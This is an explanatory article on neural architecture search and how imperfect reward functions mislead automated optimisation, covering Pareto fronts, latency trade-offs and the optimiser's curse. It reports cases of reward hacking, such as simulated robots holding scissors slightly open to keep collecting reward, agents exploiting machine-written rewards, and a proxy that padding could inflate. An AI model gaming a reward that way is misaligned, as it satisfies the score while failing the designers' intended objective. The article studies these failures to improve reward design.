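# Learning from human preferences when automated search optimises an imperfect reward

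## How automated search designs a model, and what the reward does

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. A program proposes candidate designs, trains and tests each one, and keeps those with the highest reward, a number computed from a formula the program's designers wrote beforehand. The reward is a proxy for the intended objective, which is everything the designers want from the finished model, whether or not they have written it down. For a network that sorts photographs, that might include accuracy, speed on a cheap phone, and how likely an engineer is to work out why the network made a mistake. Unlike accuracy, that likelihood is hard to compute. One option is to ask people to judge candidates and then fit a function, called a learned reward, to their answers.

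Researchers were already evolving network designs in the late 1980s. The field stayed small until Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, produced an image classifier that rivalled the best human designs of the time.

### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), divides the subject into a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. The search space is the set of designs the program may propose, which people define, usually around networks that already work. A larger space, built from primitive operations rather than hand-picked decisions, is more likely to contain something new but takes far longer to search. The strategy picks the next candidate to try, and performance estimation scores it, either by training it in full or by using an approximation that takes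 less compute.

In its basic form the problem is

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

Here $a$ is a design from the space $\mathcal{A}$, and $w$ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner problem, ordinary training, is to find the weights with the lowest error on the training data. The outer problem, the search, is to find the design whose trained version has the lowest error on validation data, which is not used in training. The formula does not include speed, size or whether anyone can understand $a$, so two designs that differ only in those respects score the same.

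### A space small enough to write out

The search space in *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020), for example, consists of image classifiers built from three stacks of five identical cells, and the designs differ only in what is inside the cell. Each cell has four nodes, with an edge between every pair, making six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, 3-by-3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes data through unchanged, or "zeroize", which deletes the edge. A list of six choices therefore specifies a design, and there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ such lists. Skips and deletions make some of the lists equivalent, so there are only 6,466 distinct layouts.

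Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 designs on three image datasets and published the accuracy, parameter count, amount of computation and running time of each. A person who spent five minutes on each design would need about 1,300 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, and comparing every design with every other would take 122 million comparisons. This is a small test space in which every design could be trained. White and colleagues estimate that the popular DARTS space contains $10^{18}$ designs, which would take around 30 billion years to review at one second each. People can therefore review only a sample of what a search produces, and they depend on the reward for the rest.

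### One round

Suppose the program searches the NAS-Bench-201 space by evolution. It starts with a population of random cells. For each cell, it builds the full network, trains the weights, and measures accuracy on the validation images, which serves as the reward. The program then draws a few members of the population at random and picks the one with the highest reward as a parent. It makes a child by changing the operation on one edge of the parent. For example, it might replace a convolution with a skip connection. Every cell has 24 neighbours that differ by one operation, since each of the six edges has four alternatives. The program trains and scores the child in the same way and adds it to the population. In regularised evolution, a widely used version, it then removes the oldest member, even if that member is the best so far, and begins the next round.

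The scoring step passes only one number back to the selection step. If a child is slower or harder to understand than its parent, that affects which of them reproduces only if the number reflects it.

Because Dong and Yang know the score of every cell, they can check how close a search gets to the best one. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, the best cell reaches 94.37% test accuracy. Over 500 runs, regularised evolution averaged 93.92%, reinforcement learning 93.85% and random sampling 93.70%. Random sampling does well here partly because good cells are common in a space that experts designed. White and colleagues report that random sampling does poorly in large, diverse spaces.

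### How the program chooses what to try

Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to produce whatever earns reward. A small network called the controller wrote out a design one token at a time: filter height, filter width, stride, number of filters, then the next layer. A second program trained the resulting network, and the controller's reward was the cube of that network's validation accuracy. This reward made the controller more likely to produce similar designs. Cubing keeps designs in the same order but widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 90% and 95% become 0.73 and 0.86. The run trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. White and colleagues report that the search used 800 graphics processors for two weeks, and that the approach became less popular after evolution and Bayesian optimisation beat it in direct comparisons.

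Bayesian optimisation chooses each candidate more carefully so that it can train fewer of them. It fits a statistical model to the designs scored so far and uses it to predict the reward of untried designs and how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function balances predicted reward and uncertainty, and the program trains the design with the highest value.

In current work, language models write the candidates as program code, but papers differ in how much of the search they give to the model. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) had a language model write a strong starting design and divide it into slots, each with several alternative modules. Ordinary evolutionary search then explored the combinations. The complete system beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. The model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, after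 which the evolutionary search made further gains, reducing the error on one image task from 45.1% to 38.7%. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) used no preset search space. One agent proposed an idea, and another coded it as a complete network. The reward was the score from a short training run plus a bonus for having few parameters.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, imitated a laboratory most closely. They set up sixteen agents, all running GPT-6 Astra and each with a background in a different scientific discipline, to improve a kind of language model that reads text through a fixed-size memory. In each of 80 iterations, one agent proposes a change, two reviewers check it, and another agent codes it. The program rejects any design whose training step takes at least 1.2 times as long as the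 baseline's, and trains the rest. It then measures how much each trained design improves on the baseline at predicting the next word, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from earlier in the text. It divides each gain by a fixed scale to make the three comparable, and averages them into a score that Liu and colleagues call utility. They use "reward" for the amount by which a new design's utility exceeds that of the best design known when the iteration began, or zero if it falls short. The agent that proposed the design receives this reward, and the program uses it in choosing which agent proposes next.

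Each agent keeps private notes, but all of them can read a shared record of proposals, reviews, separate measurements and general lessons, so they work from much more than a single score. The choice of score still matters a good deal. When Liu and colleagues had the search optimise next-word prediction alone, it moved towards improvements that carried over less consistently to the other tests.

All of these methods need a lot of compute because the candidates have to be trained. Researchers have put much work into estimating a candidate's performance with less compute, such as by training for fewer steps, using less data, or scoring an untrained network from a single batch of images. A bad estimate can ruin a search. The DARTS method trains one large network that contains every design, then uses the learned weights to choose one. On NAS-Bench-201, it chose a cell made entirely of skip connections,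 with 54.3% test accuracy, about 39 percentage points below what random sampling found. Dong and Yang suspect the cause was settings tuned for a different search space. White and colleagues describe a more general bias in the method towards skip connections.

### Proxies, evaluators and the Pareto front

A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of something hard to measure. For example, a short training run is a proxy for a long one. The evaluator is whatever assigns the reward, whether a script, a person or another model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of evaluator in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their reward averages two measured gains with a mark from a language model that judges each design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. They compressed the measured gains so that neither could dominate. Late in the search,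 further measured gains therefore barely changed the total, and the judge's mark had more influence.

*Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) introduces a proxy for interpretability called introspectability. It takes the network's average internal activity for each class of image, such as cats or trucks, and measures how far apart those averages are for every pair of classes. No person takes part in the measurement. The idea is that a network that separates classes internally is easier to debug.

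With two criteria there may be no single best candidate. Take four invented designs:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0.20 |
| B | 92% | 0.45 |
| C | 91% | 0.40 |
| D | 85% | 0.60 |

B beats C on both criteria, so C can be dropped. Among A, B and D, any gain on one criterion comes with a loss on the other, so these three make up the Pareto front. To rank them, the designers need a rule, usually a weighted sum of accuracy, as a fraction, plus a weight times the score. With the same measurements, A wins at a weight of 0.05, B at 0.2 and D at 1. The weight reflects the designers' view of what a point of accuracy is worth, which they may never have thought about directly.

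A search can also keep the whole front and leave someone to choose a point on it later, as Carmichael and colleagues did in the NAS-Bench-201 space. On CIFAR-10, their search reached a highest introspectability of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for a search for accuracy alone. The best accuracy hardly changed (87.7% against 87.9%), but the population's median accuracy fell from 84% to 75%. The quality of the front also depends on the proxies used. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that padding a network with blocks that do nothing could inflate their introspectability score. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the evaluator without meeting the intended objective.

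### Two things called reward

So far, "reward" has mostly meant a score for ranking finished designs. In reinforcement learning, it has an older meaning, the signal that trains an agent while it acts in a task. For example, a simulated robot hand might receive a small reward at every time step for moving closer to a cube. The agent adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward.

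Both uses can occur in one system. In *Eureka*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots, sixteen at a time. Each function is used to train its own policy, a separate task score ranks the functions, and the model revises the best one. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Rewards within a single batch can vary greatly in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one round of the method on a button-pressing task, with eight machine-written rewards that were all working code. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

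The task of choosing a reward has a formal statement, the reward design problem:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the designers could write. $\mathcal{A}$ now stands for the learning procedure, which takes a reward $R$ and returns a trained policy, and $F$ is the designers' own standard for judging that policy. The expectation is there because training involves chance. A grasping reward might add up closeness to the object, contact and height, while $F$ asks only how reliably the robot picks the thing up. The formula fits architecture search as well if $\mathcal{A}$ is the entire search, $R$ the number that ranks candidates, and $F$ the designers' verdict on the design that comes out. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Ma and colleagues call $F$ the fitness, whereas Xu and colleagues use "fitness" for the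 number their search maximises, which is $R$.)

Setting $R$ equal to $F$ can be a mistake even when $F$ is available, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, which first framed the problem this way. Their agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking mattered only because a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best one penalised thirst. It clearly beat every reward based on hunger alone, because an agent with limited time learns faster if the reward directs it towards the water. The size of the penalty mattered too. Other rewards kept the agent's thirst down far more of the time but led to lower fitness, because drinking became an end in itself.

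In that grid, $F$ was a counter in a program. No such counter exists for whether an engineer can understand a network, so the designers can measure $F$ only by showing candidates to people. Evidence about how rewards go wrong, and how human judgments can correct them, comes from both agent training and design search, but findings from one don't automatically apply to the other. An agent in training may receive a reward at every step, and each reward can change its behaviour slightly. A candidate design usually gets one score, after hours of computation, and the search uses that score to decide whether to derive new designs from it.

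## Why a reward with several terms is often wrong on the first attempt

Suppose a team wants an image classifier for a phone. The network should be accurate and it should answer quickly. The search needs one number per candidate, so the team multiplies accuracy by a factor for speed:

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{latency}}{80\ \text{ms}}\right)^{w}.$$

Latency is the time the network takes to process one image, 80 ms is the team's target, and $w$ is a negative number that sets how much speed counts. To write this formula, the team had to choose the criteria, how to measure them, the kind of formula that combines them, and the value of $w$. A mistake in any of these choices can give the wrong design the highest reward. If the team then adjusts the formula by watching a few searches, it may end up with numbers that work only for those searches.

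### A criterion left out

The formula has no term for whether an engineer can understand the network. Leaving a criterion out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If two networks are equally fast, the more accurate one ranks higher, even if it is only a hundredth of a point more accurate and nobody can understand it.

Early architecture searches also left speed out of the reward. One produced NASNet, an image classifier that scored 74.0% on the ImageNet dataset but took 183 ms per image on a Pixel 1 phone. *MnasNet* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) searched the same space of designs with latency in the reward and found a network that took 100 ms and scored 72.0%. Some teams would accept the lower accuracy for the extra speed and others wouldn't, but they don't face that choice when accuracy is the only term in the reward.

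A reward may have to cover many criteria. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews rewards that researchers had written to train driving agents. It lists eight kinds of outcome that matter in a drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. A reward that counts progress but omits the passengers' experience can still give the highest score to a ride with frequent hard braking. The measures that regulators and companies use, such as miles per collision, cover only two of the eight.

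Designers can also count the same thing twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, so that damage to the car counts under both. The same could easily happen with networks. Carmichael and colleagues found that designs with high introspectability, their proxy for interpretability, also tended to have fewer parameters and train faster. A reward with bonuses for both small size and introspectability would partly count size twice, and the designers might not notice.

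### A poor proxy

Many searches have used the number of multiplications and additions in a network as a proxy for its speed, because a program can count them without a phone. Tan and colleagues measured 183 ms for NASNet on a phone and 113 ms for MobileNet, a hand-designed network, even though NASNet uses slightly fewer of these operations (564 million against 575 million). They therefore ran every candidate on real phones during the search. They also gave up the common proxy of searching on a small image dataset and enlarging the winning design afterwards, because enlarging a network changes its latency. Instead, they searched on ImageNet, with a short training run for each candidate.

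Timing networks on real phones also has problems. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* that the same network's running time could differ by several milliseconds between two phones. For their search method, TuNAS, they returned to a proxy, estimating a network's running time by adding up the times of its operations from a table. Their estimates agreed closely with times measured on a Pixel 1 for 100 random designs from each of two search spaces.

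Interpretability is harder to check in this way, because the thing to compare against is a person's understanding. For introspectability, Carmichael and colleagues use this formula:

$$\text{introspectability} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{c<k} D\big(\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}, \bar{\Phi}^{(k)}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of classes, and $\bar{\Phi}^{(c)}$ is a list of the average activity of every unit in the network over the images of class $c$. $D$ is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists are proportional to each other and grows as they diverge.

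When Carmichael and colleagues' search, XNAS, maximised accuracy and introspectability together on the CIFAR-10 images, the median introspectability of the population was 0.196, compared with 0.077 in a search for accuracy alone. Median accuracy fell by about ten points, as mentioned earlier. Whether the gain justifies that drop depends on whether people understand the new networks better, but the researchers report only computational checks and no test with people. In one check, they gave 20% of the images wrong labels and flagged images whose activity was unusual compared with the average for their class. Among the most suspicious fifth of images, highly introspectable networks exposed about 20% more of the wrong labels. In another, they used the distances between classes to predict which classes a network would confuse. The correlation with the actual confusions was 0.85 for highly introspectable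 networks and 0.59 for the others.

These results are useful to an engineer who debugs with those distances. They are weak evidence of interpretability more generally, because both checks rely on the same kind of distance that the search maximised. An engineer who inspects the network in another way may find it no easier to follow, and a different proxy for interpretability might well rank the same networks differently. The more introspectable designs also had more pooling layers and fewer convolutions, and some networks that scored high on introspectability classified images no better than chance.

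Proxies can go wrong even for quantities that look easy to measure. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress towards a destination by the fraction of the route that the car has covered. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would average a score of one half, and so would a service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. They say they would much rather commute with the service that cancels.

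### The wrong exchange rate

Even with the right criteria and sound measurements, the team still has to set $w$, and its value can decide which design wins. Suppose design A has 94% accuracy at 80 ms and design B has 92% at 40 ms. A runs at the target speed, so its speed factor is 1 and its reward is 0.940 for any $w$. B's reward is $0.92 \times 0.5^{w}$, which is 0.966 when $w = -0.07$, so B wins, but 0.933 when $w = -0.02$, so A wins. The two designs tie when $0.5^{w} = 0.94/0.92$, which gives $w \approx -0.031$.

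Few designers could say in advance what the exponent $w$ should be. They can more easily think about how much accuracy they would give up to halve the latency. At $w = -0.07$, a 40 ms design beats A if its accuracy is above 89.5%, while at $w = -0.02$ it needs more than 92.7%. Engineers who try both kinds of network on a phone may well have an opinion about this trade-off, even if they couldn't choose $w$ directly.

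The 80 ms target has no effect on the ranking. Dividing every latency by 80 multiplies every reward by the same constant, so a target of 40 ms or 200 ms would leave the order unchanged. A team might think it had asked for a network that runs in 80 ms, when it had only set how much speed counts towards the reward.

Tan and colleagues used this formula with $w = -0.07$ and a target of 75 ms. They had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, and they wanted two designs that differed in this way to score the same. That requires $1.05 \times 2^{w} = 1$, or $w = -\log_2 1.05 \approx -0.07$. The weight therefore reflects what the available networks can offer, rather than anyone's view of what a faster phone is worth. This worked well for their purpose, which was to find good designs at several latencies in one search and choose among them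 later. From about 8,000 sampled designs they obtained, among others, a network with 75.2% accuracy at 78 ms, which was 0.5 points more accurate than a version of the hand-designed MobileNetV2 and 1.8 times as fast.

The same choice of $w$ causes problems for a team that wants a single network at a fixed speed. If fast and slow designs score nearly the same, a small change elsewhere in the search can decide which kind it selects.

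### The wrong formula

Bender and colleagues had this problem when they searched for the most accurate network that would run in a fixed time, as a car's vision system might require. With the formula above, they had to repeat each search with seven exponents, from −0.03 to −0.09, to be reasonably sure of landing near their target. Their experiments therefore took about seven times as much computation. When they changed the search space or details of the algorithm, they had to tune the exponent again. Even with the exponent fixed at −0.07, five identical searches returned networks with latencies between 74 and 82 ms.

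Tan and colleagues had also tried a stricter version. In it, a design within the target simply scores its accuracy, and a design over the target has its accuracy multiplied by (latency/target) to the power −1. Bender and colleagues proposed a third version, which penalises any distance from the target in either direction:

$$R = \text{accuracy} + \beta\left|\frac{\text{latency}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|, \qquad \beta < 0.$$

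We can see how much the choice of formula matters by adding an invented design C, which has 95% accuracy at 88 ms, slightly over the 80 ms target.

| Formula | A (94%, 80 ms) | B (92%, 40 ms) | C (95%, 88 ms) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, $w = -0.07$ | 0.940 | 0.966 | 0.944 | B |
| Original, $w = -0.02$ | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.948 | C |
| Strict limit | 0.940 | 0.920 | 0.864 | A |
| Absolute value, $\beta = -0.07$ | 0.940 | 0.885 | 0.943 | C |

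All four rows are plausible translations of "accurate, and about 80 ms", and each of the three designs wins at least once. If 80 ms is a real deadline, C is useless and two of the rows pick it. (In the last row, a $\beta$ beyond −0.1 would put A back on top.)

The absolute-value formula penalises networks for being faster than the target. A design with 94% accuracy at 40 ms matches A on accuracy and runs twice as fast, yet it scores 0.905 to A's 0.940. Bender and colleagues chose this deliberately, because larger networks are usually more accurate and they assume that a network with time to spare could have been bigger and better. The formula works when that assumption holds and only the deadline matters. Their searches with a target of 84 ms returned networks that averaged 84.1 ± 0.4 ms. The original formula gave 79.5 ± 3.3 ms, with about the same accuracy (74.8% against 75.0%). The absolute-value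 formula would not suit a team that also wanted to save battery, since that team would value the extra speed.

The new formula also made tuning much easier, though $\beta$ still has to be large enough in magnitude. With $\beta$ at −0.01, the designs sampled near the end of the search averaged 134 ms, and at −0.02 they averaged 104 ms. Between −0.05 and −1.00, the average stayed within about a millisecond of the target.

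Most designers add the terms together, which causes its own problems. Knox and colleagues point out that successful driving may mean both reaching the destination and not crashing. A sum can't express this well, because enough progress can make up for a crash. The terms also come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in jail, and there is no obvious rate for converting one into another. They suggest expressing the terms in money where possible, though someone still has to agree with the prices. The US Department of Transportation already puts a value on preventing a death, which was $11.6 million in 2020.

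### Weights that suit only one search

The strict-limit formula ranks A, B and C as a team with a firm deadline would, but Bender and colleagues found that it can still steer a search to the wrong latency. Their program's controller holds a probability for every option at every position in the network and samples candidates from those probabilities, so the candidates' latencies vary. If the latencies are spread around 80 ms, many candidates exceed the limit, and a candidate 10% over it loses 9% of its reward. By Tan and colleagues' rule of thumb, a candidate 10% under the limit loses only about 0.7% of its accuracy. The controller therefore gets a higher average reward by favouring candidates below the limit. When Bender and colleagues made the penalty too heavy, it sampled designs at about 75 ms, although the target was closer to 85 ms.

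Singh and colleagues similarly found that the best reward for a hungry agent was a different function from the one they used to judge the agent. A reward has to suit the program that maximises it as well as the people who wrote it. Designers usually handle this by running a search, looking at the result, changing a weight and running the search again. They risk choosing a weight that corrects for a quirk of that particular program.

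Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in training agents in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call a reward overfit if it beats another reward in the setup (the learning algorithm and its settings) where its designer tuned it, but loses to that same reward across a wider range of setups. For their experiments, they adapted Singh and colleagues' grid of food and water. In their version, a reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

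Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards, varying the learning algorithm, the learning rate and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. They ranked the rewards by how well the resulting agents stayed fed. The rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. Some rewards worked well with one setting and badly with another, even though the agents' world had only one source of food, one source of water and a few walls.

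Tuning a reward on one algorithm also makes search methods hard to compare, because any other algorithm tested with that reward starts at a disadvantage. Tests that remove a component from an algorithm to see whether the component helps have the same problem. Performance may drop only because the designers tuned the reward with that component in place.

### How often it goes wrong

Knox and colleagues give the most detailed account of rewards in use. They read 19 papers on driving agents, studied ten of them closely, and drew up eight checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four indicates a definite fault. A reward fails one of these if it gives credit for a style of driving instead of its results, ranks two drives in the opposite order from people, favours riskier driving than people would accept, or has a loophole that agents have found. The other four are warning signs: a missing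 outcome, an outcome counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and a paper that leaves out part of the problem's definition.

Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to calculate the totals, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. Those seven penalised a crash too little relative to what they gave for progress along the route.

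The check on risk can show that a reward favours dangerous driving even when its ranking of outcomes looks right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a completed trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is better than staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in every six trips. Knox and colleagues calculated this point for the nine driving rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Even the strictest reward would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

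One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A light penalty can also be practical, because a heavy one may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves, but none of the papers they describe did this. These were also the final rewards from published work, after any tuning. All eight groups of authors who described their process said they had tuned the weights or the terms by trial and error.

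Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward in this way. They then watched 30 experts choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward to try to train the best agent they could on the hunger grid. Of these 30, 68% overfit their reward to their algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward for which the best possible behaviour did not accomplish the task they had in mind.

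Booth and colleagues trace part of this to how the experts thought about the four numbers. They tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, but a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is fed, half a point for hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for thirsty. These values seem to rank the situations sensibly, but their total can favour an agent that never eats. If the agent walks between food and water for 20 steps and spends 5 fed, 10 hungry but not thirsty, and 5 thirsty (the timings are invented), it earns 5 points. It would earn about 10 by standing beside the water, drinking and never eating.

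Language models make similar mistakes when they write rewards. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted the failures among rewards from Eureka, the method by Ma and colleagues in which a language model writes and revises reward code. Over 20 tasks with simulated robot hands, 10.4% of the rewards were exploitable, meaning that agents scored highly while failing the task. Another 21.2% gave no useful signal, and both reward and success stayed near zero. For a newer method, URDP, the figures were 4.7% and 12.6%. In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for their being open. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward. In another, the language model added a term for how fast a pot was rising, which sounds relevant to lifting but was so noisy that training collapsed.

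Yang and colleagues also tested rewards that a language model had written in one pass, with no feedback. People operated a real robot and recorded 25 successes and 25 failures on each of three tasks. On average, the rewards scored the successful attempt higher than the failed one in 53.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which reached 96.5%. Their main experiments used a single open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger model might do better.

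Eureka filters out bad reward drafts using a separate task score, so they do limited harm there. A team that wants an understandable network has no such score to filter its drafts with.

Most of this evidence comes from training agents, so neither 53% nor 10.4% estimates the failure rate for architecture rewards. Direct counts for architecture search are scarce, and the closest evidence is probably Bender and colleagues' experience of repeatedly tuning one exponent. Some of the faults depend on rewarding an agent at every step. For instance, 13 of the 19 driving papers rewarded habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane, to help agents learn. A candidate network gets one score at the end, so its designers have less need for such hints, and errors from summing rewards over time can't arise. But the designers still have to choose criteria, find proxies and set trade-offs by hand, and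 architecture search doesn't make those choices easier.

### Checking a formula against people's rankings

A team can catch some of these errors before it starts a search. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to compare several outcomes, rank the same outcomes by the reward, and measure how far the two agree. When there are no ties, their measure is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. They designed it for the behaviour of agents, but the arithmetic works equally well for networks. Suppose the team has a firm deadline of 80 ms and ranks the designs in the earlier table A, B, C. The strict-limit formula agrees on all three pairs and scores 1. The other three formulas each agree on one pair and disagree on two, so they score −1/3.

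In a study on the hunger grid, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often when they had access to this measure, and they reported less mental effort. The group was small and the task was simple. The measure compares rankings, so it can't show how a particular search will respond to the reward. For example, the formula that scores 1 here can push a controller well below its target.

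### Keeping the whole Pareto front

One alternative is to drop the weights and keep the whole front. Carmichael and colleagues did this because weighted sums need hand-tuned coefficients, work badly with criteria on very different scales, and tend to find designs bunched in one small part of the front. In the phone example, A, B and C are all on the front for accuracy and latency, so the search would keep all three, and nobody would need to know that the order of A and B flips at −0.031.

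The team eventually has to ship one network, though. If it picks A over B, it judges two points of accuracy to be worth more than 40 ms, which is the same judgment as choosing a $w$ between −0.031 and zero. The advantage is that people make this judgment with real candidates in front of them. Knox and colleagues similarly argue that when a driving agent is trained on several objectives, someone usually has to choose how to combine them before the car can drive, and most of their checks apply to that choice as well.

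People also have to choose the criteria, and a Pareto search cannot fix a bad one. The networks that were highly introspectable but no better than chance at their task can be on the Pareto front if no other network scores as high on introspectability. When Carmichael and colleagues measured the quality of their fronts, they had to set a minimum accuracy so that such networks would not count.

Adding criteria to be safe leaves more designs to choose between at the end. Suppose a search produces 1,000 designs, and a design's score on one criterion gives no information about its scores on the others. On average, the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on every criterion, would contain seven or eight designs with two criteria, 29 with three and about 157 with five. Comparing every pair of those 157 designs would take a person about 12,000 judgments. Criteria that conflict,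 as accuracy and speed usually do, make the front even larger.

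## What search does to an error in the reward

A team might check its reward on a few dozen ordinary designs and find that the scores usually match people's preferences. The search then applies that reward to thousands of designs and returns the one with the highest score. A design can score highest because the reward greatly overrates it, so the reward tends to be less accurate for the winner than for the designs the team checked.

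### Why the winner is overrated

Let $V$ be how well a candidate meets the intended objective, and let the reward be

$$R = V + E,$$

where $E$ is the error. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error averages zero, so the reward is right on average. It puts a random pair of candidates in the right order 75% of the time, which would score 0.5 on Muslimani and colleagues' measure of agreement.

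A candidate can earn a high reward by being good or by having a lucky error. Here the two have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R = r] = \frac{r}{2}.$$

The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest reward among $n$ candidates is $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$ on average, where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Since $m_{10} \approx 1.54$, the best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 and is truly worth about 1.1. Since $m_{1000} \approx 3.24$, the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is truly worth about 2.3. The winner of the larger search therefore has an error of about 2.3, even though the errors average zero across all candidates.

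Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, cite the curse when they point out that the best score from several noisy searches rises with the number of searches, which makes it hard to compare methods given different numbers of attempts.

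In this simple case, the curse does limited harm. The candidate with the highest reward is still the best choice given what the team knows, and a larger search still finds better designs. The team can halve the winning reward to get an unbiased estimate of its value. It can also average several measurements of each candidate. Averaging four independent measurements cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, which raises the value of the winner among 1,000 candidates from about 2.3 to about 2.9.

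*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures the effect of selecting on an imperfect score. The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because training starts from random weights, they trained each of ten probe types 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. On average, the chosen run's test error was 0.8 percentage points below the median run's. Choosing by test error would have given a 2.1-point improvement. For one type of probe, the chosen run was slightly worse than the median. Validation error was an imperfect guide partly by chance and partly because the team had deliberately made the validation data different from the test data.

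### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. An error of five standard deviations occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. Real evaluators can be wrong by much more than that, for example when a bug gives a broken design a huge score.

Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a feature that adds 10 to its reward and nothing to its true value. Everything else stays as before.

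| Candidates | Winner's reward, normal errors | Its true value | Winner's reward, 1% flawed | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the feature, and one of them almost certainly wins. The search is then choosing the best of those ten, so the team gains almost nothing over testing only 10 candidates. With 100 candidates the result is worse than with 10, because often exactly one candidate has the feature, and it wins however bad it is. The reward rises steadily as the number of candidates grows, so a team that watches only the reward would think the larger search was a great success.

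An error with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible, can do even more damage. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. The error then exceeds 20 in one candidate in 400, while a normally distributed true value exceeds even 10 only about once in $10^{23}$. A reward of 20 is therefore almost certainly all error, and a candidate with that reward is on average about as good as one picked at random. As the number of candidates grows, the average true value of the winner eventually falls back towards zero.

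### Designs unlike the familiar ones

The size of the error can also depend on the design. A proxy that works for ordinary networks may be unreliable for unusual ones, and a search built to find new designs will propose many of those.

Suppose that 900 candidates resemble designs the team knows, and the reward's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 100 are unfamiliar, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. True values have the same distribution in both groups. The top familiar candidate scores about 3.6 and has a true value of about 2.9. The top unfamiliar one scores about 7.9 but has a true value of only about 0.8. The reward is unbiased for both groups, but the search almost always picks from the unfamiliar group, where the reward is less informative.

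The remedy is to discount rewards by an estimate of how unreliable they are. Bayesian optimisation makes such an estimate, but uses it to favour uncertain designs. That makes sense when exploring, because testing a design will reduce the uncertainty, but not when choosing which design to ship.

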